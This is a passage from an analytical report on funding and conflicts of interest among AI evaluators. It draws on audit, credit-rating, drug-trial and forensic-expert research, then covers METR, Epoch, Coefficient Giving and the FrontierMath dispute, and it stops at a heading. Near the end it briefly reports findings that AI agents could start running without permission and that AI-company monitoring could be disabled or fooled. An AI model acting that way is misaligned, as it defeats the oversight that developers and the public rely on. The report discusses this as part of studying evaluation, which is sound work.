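Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.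 The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took their own readings, or backchecks, at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the backchecks exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. A reading just under the limit satisfies the rule without attracting attention, and making one up costs less than taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

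The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors working under it still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, which should worry anyone who relies mainly on an evaluator's good character.

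Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That average is partly driven by extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants only slightly over it. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would have led to severe penalties, so honest reports might have achieved little without a regulator willing to act on them.

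Duflo and colleagues introduced their reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors who are paid more but not checked can just keep the money, and auditors who are checked but rely on the plant for next year's work still benefit from being lenient. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began. This is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else might have changed at the turn of the year. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for pooled funding alone. A fund for AI evaluation like the one Siegel-Singh proposes would reproduce only part of the package unless somebody also assigned the evaluators and checked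 their work.

### When the payer changes and the examiner stays the same

The history of bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), the two best-known agencies, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. In the years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

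Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while investors were paying it. After issuers began paying S&P in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds expected to bring S&P higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. If S&P had merely adopted a more optimistic method that year, its ratings of other bonds should presumably have risen as well.

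This result agrees with the Gujarat experiment but is weaker evidence, because S&P chose when to switch. The American economy was also in recession in 1974, so ratings of weak borrowers could have moved for reasons unrelated to fees. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since an issuer with a contract may show the agency information that investors never see. Agencies that switched to charging issuers became relatively better at predicting default, which suggests that ratings may have become more informative as well as more generous. AI companies could make the same case for paying an evaluator directly, if the contract also gave the evaluator better access.

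An issuer that pays for a rating can also take its next bond to another agency, so the 1974 switch doesn't separate the effect of the fee from the effect of hoping for repeat business. Two other comparisons, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggest that the hope of repeat business matters a great deal. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found a larger gap between their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that rated complex loan packages. The team that monitored existing ratings assessed the packages more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Since both teams worked for the same agency, the difference had more to do with their jobs than with who ultimately paid them.

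### Favourable results that pass the usual checks

Drug research gives the sponsor more control, because a manufacturer often designs the trials it pays for. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The review could establish very little about harmful side effects, because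 only four papers had usable figures.

Standard checks of a study's quality did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no more likely to have problems with randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who received which treatment. Sponsors can affect results in other ways. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the reviewers identified, including the framing of the question, the design of the study and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a manufacturer could compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's in an otherwise well-run trial.

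Similarly, checking how well an AI evaluator ran its tests would not reveal bias in the developer's choice of tests. The drug evidence therefore supports Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should choose their own measures.

Selection could explain some of the drug results. Manufacturers know a good deal about their products before paying for a large trial, and they may prefer to fund trials they expect to succeed. Sponsored trials would then turn out better even if every researcher were honest. Lundh and colleagues believe the industry bias is real, but they rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. One of their findings is harder to attribute to selection: sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as other studies' conclusions did. Choosing good drugs to test could explain better results, but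 not conclusions that overstate those results. This finding is only suggestive because it rests on six papers.

### Loyalty to the hiring side

Examiners may also unintentionally favour whoever hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on offenders, which Big Think reported came from four real cases. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored every offender on two widely used measures of risk.

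Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have rated an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim only that some experts favour the side they think hired them. They also did not rule out the hope of further work as a cause, and experts on either side might have had that hope.

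A law blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), describes three kinds of partial expert: the hired gun who says what the client wants, the person who unconsciously tries to be a good team member, and the outlier whose sincere but unusual opinions happen to suit the client. Lawyers can pick outliers in a real case, but they could not in the experiment, because the researchers assigned each expert to a side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that most evidence of partiality comes from actual cases, where researchers can see a pattern but not its cause. Experts leaned towards the side that hired them in both the field studies and the experiment, but it is still unclear how much of the leaning in court results from lawyers' choices and how much from loyalty after hiring.

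If the problem is selection, somebody other than the AI developer should choose the evaluator. If it is loyalty, an evaluator assigned by a regulator could still come to favour the people it works with every day. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* gives two possible causes of such loyalty, a feeling of belonging to a team and tunnel vision that makes convenient evidence stand out. An evaluator who spends weeks in a developer's offices has more opportunity to feel part of the team than an expert who reads files. But a computer can score the answers to many AI tests, which leaves less room for loyalty to affect the result than a judgement about a person's character does. There is more room when an evaluator has to decide whether a result is alarming.

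Experts are also poor judges of their own bias. After the experiment, the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with others', but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that this did not change how participants saw themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators noticed bias in colleagues more than in themselves and recommended willpower and introspection as remedies. So an AI evaluator who sincerely reports that a developer's hospitality made no difference may be wrong.

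### Donors and the groups they support

Developers and their investors can also give money to organisations that advise governments but never examine the developers. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied how such gifts relate to advice on American regulations. Federal agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. Bertrand and colleagues collected most of the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016, and matched them with tax records of donations by foundations linked to the largest American companies.

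In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on. This estimate compares each company and nonprofit pair with itself over time, which accounts for pairs that are always interested in the same subjects. Recent grantees' comments also resembled the donor's comments more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, especially just after a donation. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company by name.

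Companies may be buying opinions, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments-for-sale". In an example consistent with this, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave a dental association $1 million, and the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". But a company could also find nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and help them pay for the work of commenting, without changing anyone's mind. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies could target their donations this precisely, but they don't rule it out.

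Regulators who don't know that a company has donated to a nonprofit can mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent evidence and give it too much weight, even if the donation didn't change what the nonprofit wrote. Philanthropic funding carries the same risk. If one philanthropist supports an AI evaluator, a think tank and a campaign group, a legislator who hears the same warning from all three may count it as three independent opinions. The data cover only corporate foundations, so they don't show whether donors with no product to sell have a similar effect.

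*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees contributed in a year. Still, most corporate giving is probably not political, so a donation from an AI company is weak evidence by itself that the recipient's opinions can be bought.

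*Hall of Mirrors* cannot establish whether grantees keep quiet to please a donor, because a nonprofit that stays silent leaves no comment to analyse. A researcher would have to know what the nonprofit would have published without the money. This is a serious gap, since silence is probably the easiest favour an AI policy group can do for a company that supports it. It is also the hardest favour to distinguish from a lack of time or interest.

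### The limits of disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that policies against conflicts of interest differ widely but nearly always include disclosing the conflict. Disclosure costs little and lets everyone carry on as before.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed experimentally that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Participants did not discount conflicted advice as much as they should have, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also lead advisers to exaggerate more. Some may have felt that the warning gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and others may have raised their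 estimates because they expected participants to discount the advice.

In a made-up example, a jar contains $10, and an adviser with a hidden conflict of interest values it at $12. A listener who trusts the adviser overestimates by $2. After the conflict is disclosed, the adviser raises the valuation to $15. The listener, now suspicious, subtracts only $2 and estimates $13, which is $3 too high and so worse than the estimate made without knowing about the conflict.

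Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept some researchers' suggestion that feedback, sanctions and social norms might reduce its bad effects. But they argue that the encouraging experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Unconscious bias in a doctor or an evaluator would be much harder to detect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

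These findings are evidence that disclosure isn't enough, but they don't justify secrecy. A regulator who learns that two apparently independent groups share a donor can stop counting them as two independent sources, which addresses part of the problem in *Hall of Mirrors*. But a reader who learns that Anthropic pays Accenture knows only that they may need to correct for the payment, not by how much, and correcting too much would be unfair to an evaluator that had done honest work.

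### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI evaluation is that the same examiner can report differently under different terms. AI evaluators are a small group of specialists with strong reputations, which may well help keep their reports reliable but may not make the terms unimportant. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have better reasons to do good work, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

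A small number of evaluators also makes random assignment less useful. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, so a random draw would often send the same evaluator back to the same developer, and the evaluator would expect this. Changing evaluators every year would also be wasteful if each had to spend months learning how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for audits that require this kind of learning.

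Access is a larger difference. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, but about 30% of plants still submitted none in each year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants under the old system were among them. Most AI evaluations still depend on the developer's consent. Careless developers may not invite anyone, so voluntary evaluations could make the industry look safer than it is. The need for consent also gives developers something like the power to decide whether to re-hire an evaluator, even if a central fund pays.

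Backchecks would also be difficult to copy. Two technicians can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe a few days apart, and if their readings differ widely, one of them probably made a mistake or lied. But there is no agreed measure of whether an AI company is safe. A second evaluator could check some narrower findings, such as a model's score on a set of tasks, if given the same version of the model. Duflo and colleagues also mention an economic theory in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A government institute could similarly arrange for a developer to hide a known weakness in its monitoring system and see whether the evaluator finds it. That would test the evaluator's competence and honesty about that weakness, but not its judgement about dangers that nobody has thought of.

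Money from donors doesn't guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position, even though the client was not the company being rated. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny could expose a distorted rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. A donor to an AI evaluator might own shares in the examined developer or in its rival, which could make the evaluator's report too lenient or too harsh. Publishing the methods in enough detail for hostile experts to criticise them would give some protection against both.

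## Funding records of AI evaluators

Developers run most of the evaluations they cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, traced all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran about 166, a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had taken money from a developer they were helping to evaluate.

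The paper also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of the outside work. A few funders would appear repeatedly even if donors chose evaluators at random, so the paper compared the actual pattern with chance and found significantly more concentration. That rules out luck but doesn't show that anything is wrong. Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and few donors know the field well, so the same names would recur even if donors judged every application on its merits. Concentration does make the field fragile, because losing a single donor might force several evaluators to shrink at once.

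This analysis covers only the money that evaluators and funders disclose. If developers made hidden payments, evaluators would look more independent than they are. Funding would also look too concentrated if small donors were unlisted. Some secrecy is deliberate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its information, including information about its funding and its relationships with developers. System cards are also incomplete, because developers write them and can choose not to mention an outside test. They would also miss any investigation that began after the release. A simple count of evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as months of work.

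### Income and payers

AI evaluators disclose their funding in different ways. METR files a yearly tax return, available in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and announced its latest funding commitments in *Updates*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview by Smith (2026), reports the latest large grant to Redwood Research. LMArena, a company that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, disclosed its sales in a press release when it raised money from investors (LMArena, 2026).

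| Organisation | Latest income, grant or budget | Main sources of money | Do developers pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million in contributions (2024); about $71 million in commitments (six months to August 2026) | Foundations, individuals and pooled funds; some government money | No, but they give it free use of models |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant (November 2025) | Coefficient Giving | Unclear |
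| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed donations (January to October 2026) | Coefficient Giving | Yes, for some projects |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | Philanthropy | Unclear |
| Transluce | Unclear | Philanthropy | Unclear |
| LMArena | Sales at a yearly rate of over $30 million (December 2025); $150 million from investors | Customers and venture capital | Yes |
| UK AISI | £100 million initial commitment (2023) | British government | Not for testing |
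| CAISI | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | US Congress | No |

These amounts are not directly comparable. A grant may last several years, a commitment is not yet cash, and a yearly rate is accurate only if recent sales continue. The two government figures are also old, dating from when both institutes were new. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), but a reader would need to know the size of any payments to judge how much financial pressure those norms have to counter.

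LMArena reached its $30 million rate, more than twice METR's income for all of 2024, less than four months after it began selling evaluations. Its customers include AI developers, and OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their models. Developers will evidently pay well for measurements that help them sell a product, but they have less reason to pay for a finding that might delay one. This is probably why donors finance most of the work on severe risks. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

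Commercial evaluators have investors with interests of their own. LMArena's include Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen is suspicious of AI safety groups because of who paid them, but that suspicion could apply equally to LMArena, which his firm partly owns.

Donors also pay for work that governments need. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' gifts, describes the public institutes in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) as small teams that depend on outside expertise. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to develop tests that the European AI Office can use to check whether models manipulate people. It also gave $63,000 to a coalition whose format for recording evaluation results CAISI has adopted. FAR.AI had already secured more than $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30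 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

In the same half-year, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. It was therefore funding both evaluators and a campaign to protect a government evaluator. But Founders Pledge published the grants side by side, so a legislator who read the list would see that the recipients shared a donor.

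### METR's growth and its policy on payment

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a programme of the conference organisation TED that brings donors together. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation, of which METR would receive about $17 million. METR's tax return for 2024 lists $13,603,035 in contributions, or 99.7% of its revenue. The rest was investment income. The return reports no fees for services, which supports METR's statement that AI companies do not pay it, at least for 2024.

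METR then grew much faster than it had planned. It told donors in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, $15 million in all. By 14 August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times that total.

The new commitments do not necessarily make METR rich. Its job advertisements have offered up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard, while the best-paid person in its 2024 tax return received about $275,000, including money from related organisations. If METR paid 50 people the top advertised salary, its payroll would be about $25 million a year, and the commitments would cover less than three years of it. The actual payroll is presumably smaller, but METR also has other costs. It competes with developers for staff, so developers' salaries help determine how much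 money an independent evaluator needs. Barnes has said that METR finds recruiting harder than fundraising.

METR has also become stricter about gifts. In an earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said it would accept donations from developers' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donations from developers' employees. This rule is costly to adopt now, when many of those employees are becoming wealthy, so it is some evidence that METR takes the conflict of interest seriously.

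The remaining gift is the free use of models, which METR once described as "compute credits" and non-public access. Several developers have let METR use their models for research even when it was not evaluating them. METR said in the forum appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this access as an example. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the conflict is without knowing what the tokens are worth. If they would have cost METR $4 million at list price (an invented figure), they would have equalled almost half of its 2024 spending of $8.2 million. METR could now afford to buy more of its tokens for public models, which would remove part of the problem, but developers do not sell access to unreleased models.

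### Coefficient Giving and shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the most important donor in this field. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have provided most of the roughly $7 billion it has given to all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and expected to give $2 billion in 2026. It also increasingly advises other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than her and her husband.

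*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical blog post, estimates that Coefficient recommends where roughly a third of AI safety money goes. Some evaluators depend on it far more heavily. Between June 2022 and October 2026, Coefficient gave Epoch AI about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the donations to Epoch with a stated amount. Nearly half came in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch also receives money from contracts and smaller gifts, so Coefficient's share of its total income must be lower. Even so, Epoch would probably have to lay off many of its staff if Coefficient stopped giving.

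Coefficient's ties to developers are older than its ties to most evaluators. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It wanted to influence how OpenAI approached safety. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* has listed him as a member of Coefficient's board, though he may no longer be one. Coefficient forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but this rule does not cover its main donors' holdings.

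Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The critic Bass (2026) claims that Moskovitz put his shares into Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", because its funders would suffer if Anthropic failed. METR's tax return contradicts the literal claim, but an indirect financial link is harder to check. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, but it isn't exhaustive, and it includes pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden without identifying their contributors. Bass's argument applies better to Redwood and Epoch, which Coefficient supports directly.

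More donors may soon be in the same position. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Ransohoff assumed that donors would spend 10% of their assets a year, and Berger pointed out that this would come to around $40 billion annually, as much as four or five Gates Foundations give. Fortune (2026) reported a lower estimate of $300 billion in new wealth for philanthropy, and put all US charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion. An extra $40 billion would add about 6% to that total.

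The rate of spending is the weakest part of the projection. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and many donors use funds with no minimum. At 5%, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion. Geneva Global, a firm that advises donors, expects in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that the new donors will spend closer to the minimum, as earlier ones did. Berger himself said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would handle. Anthropic has since completed its listing, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a "blockbuster". Most of this wealth will probably go to causes other than AI, but evaluators need far less money. A gift of 0.2% of $40 billion in a single year would be $80 million, more than METR's $71 million.

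Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The simplest danger is that a serious accident could cause AI shares to fall, reducing donors' wealth just when evaluators had most to investigate. AI safety groups have already lost money this way. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An evaluator can protect itself with cash reserves and donors whose money comes from outside AI, and METR seems better placed to do this than Epoch.

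### Whether a donor's shares give an evaluator a motive

The more serious accusation is that evaluators will go easy on a company in which their donors own shares. Bass's figures may be wrong, but they help estimate how strong this motive could be. Suppose a foundation owns $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, spends 10% of its assets a year, and gives 1% of its spending to one evaluator. The evaluator receives $7.7 million a year. If it publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 1%, the foundation loses $77 million, but the evaluator's grant falls by only $77,000 if the foundation keeps spending at the same rates. An evaluator could easily lose more than that by hiding a problem that later became public.

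The motive is much stronger in two cases. First, a finding that ruined Anthropic would cost the evaluator its whole grant, so it might hesitate to publish the most important findings while publishing minor criticism freely. Second, the evaluator would have reason to keep quiet if it expected the foundation to punish it for a report that damaged Anthropic. The foundation has a financial reason to punish it, since the foundation's loss of $77 million is ten times the grant. But a foundation that cared mainly about its shares could protect them more cheaply by not funding evaluations.

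Bass would reply that a friendly evaluator is worth paying for because it makes Anthropic look responsible. If so, evaluators with Anthropic-linked donors should be more lenient towards Anthropic than towards its competitors. Experts could test this by grading the severity of published findings without knowing the donors or developers, but there are probably too few reports for a convincing result yet. OpenAI also has a reason to worry, because Redwood, whose main donor reportedly owns shares in OpenAI's chief rival, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI invited Redwood to help, which suggests it did not expect unfair treatment.

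Bass also thinks that evaluators may exaggerate danger, since alarm brings money to safety groups and publicity to Anthropic. A METR study from November 2026 shows how difficult this is to judge. Newsroom America describes it as a heavily redacted report which says that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. A campaigner might read this as a warning, and an investor as a reason to buy shares. Results that METR published later that month would please neither. METR's staff judged that none of the new evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An organisation that only wanted to make AI look powerful would have had little reason to publicise these results.

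### Bak-Coleman's map and the replies to it

Bak-Coleman published his map of these ties in November 2026. He began with the members of the AI Evaluator Forum and drew links to AI companies, charities and billionaires, with a source for each link. He simplified the result to a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the head of the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which also has effective altruist funding.

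Bak-Coleman accepts that independence is a matter of degree. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". He concludes that these organisations may have manufactured only the appearance of independence.

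His map is good evidence that the ties exist, but it makes very different ties look alike. A grant that pays most of an evaluator's salaries is much more likely to influence it than a job someone left years ago. He also says that the map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to make it. The comparison with oil is less damaging than it first seems, because donors can turn against the industry that made them rich, and the origin of their money does not by itself show what they want from a grant. The Rockefeller Family Fund, for example, whose money originally came from oil, paid for journalism that investigated what Exxon had known about climate change.

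Evaluators can answer that donors do not control what they publish. Epoch AI asks for full editorial independence before it accepts a project, and METR receives unrestricted gifts in batches through its donation platform. These terms prevent a donor from altering a report, but an evaluator may still worry about its next grant, as auditors in Gujarat worried about repeat business from the plants they audited. Long grants would help more, as would a donor's promise to ignore the findings when deciding whether to renew.

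Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have already given their stakes away. The reply is right about personal greed, since Moskovitz cannot spend a foundation's shares on himself. But if the shares rise, the foundation can give more to the causes he cares about, and a committed philanthropist may care about that a great deal. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but if Bass's figures are roughly right, a foundation that sold early would have given up billions of dollars for its other causes. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it has less of a personal stake in the companies' rivalry than others do.

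The best reply is that these evaluators have published criticism of the companies they supposedly protect. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running without permission on a small scale. It also found that a person acting in place of an AI model could disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would be unlikely to have published these findings. But readers cannot tell from published criticism what an evaluator chose to leave out, and Bertrand and colleagues had the same difficulty with charities that stayed silent.

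Bak-Coleman has a stronger case about public trust. He says he is concerned with legitimacy as well as actual influence, and an honest evaluator could still fail to convince people who dislike its donors. Donors from outside the AI industry and the effective altruism movement would help build that trust even if the reports stayed the same.

### FrontierMath

The clearest dispute over an evaluator's funding concerned OpenAI's direct payment to Epoch for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 and kept most of the answers private. It did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored around 2%.

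OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a separate set that would let Epoch check results independently. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material it could access. Some mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

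There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different model in December and had probably let it use more computing power. The more important problem was that readers of the December result did not know to ask how OpenAI had used its access. Mathematicians who objected to working for OpenAI had also lost the chance to refuse.

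Epoch has since relied mainly on disclosure. It promises to reveal any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and it now discloses OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath in its list of clients. Coefficient gave Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. Epoch has continued to work for AI developers. In 2026 OpenAI was again a client, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to unsolved problems, and Google DeepMind had Epoch evaluate a mathematics system. Epoch has also worked for xAI and, on a small pilot, for Anthropic.

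These contracts may be reasonable. Epoch charges at least what an industry consultant would and uses the profit to subsidise its public research. But it publishes the exact amounts of its donations and lists its contracts without prices, so readers can calculate how much it depends on Coefficient but not on OpenAI. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies. This gives it a more direct interest in the industry than a donor's shares would, though how much that matters depends on the size of the holding.

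### Developers' gifts to outside research

Developers also fund research that does not evaluate their own models. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project began with £15 million, and its partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. Because the institute runs the fund, developers can contribute without choosing who receives the money, a power that proved harmful in Gujarat. The arrangement also makes the institute a partner of companies whose models it tests. The sums are small enough that Britain could replace them, so they probably give the developers little influence over the tests.

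The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, could become far more important. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Smith expects the foundation and Coefficient to be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. The foundation has already hired a Coefficient employee to lead its work on disease, and Berger says the two organisations overlap in the causes they choose.

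An evaluator funded by the OpenAI Foundation would have a much more direct conflict of interest than one with a grant from Coefficient. The foundation owns part of OpenAI and also controls it, so it could influence the evaluator's access to OpenAI's models as well as its funding. Bak-Coleman compares AI evaluation with a supposedly independent anti-smoking foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. The comparison is unfair to METR, which refuses developers' money, but it would be hard to dismiss if the OpenAI Foundation became a major funder of the organisations that examine OpenAI. Its grants would do more for independence if they went to research on other subjects, or to a fund that someone else controlled.

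## Legislative records: what each side supported and opposed

Legislatures publish dated versions of each bill and often list its supporters and opponents. A reader can see when legislators removed an audit clause, but usually not who asked them to.

### Requests the two sides made together

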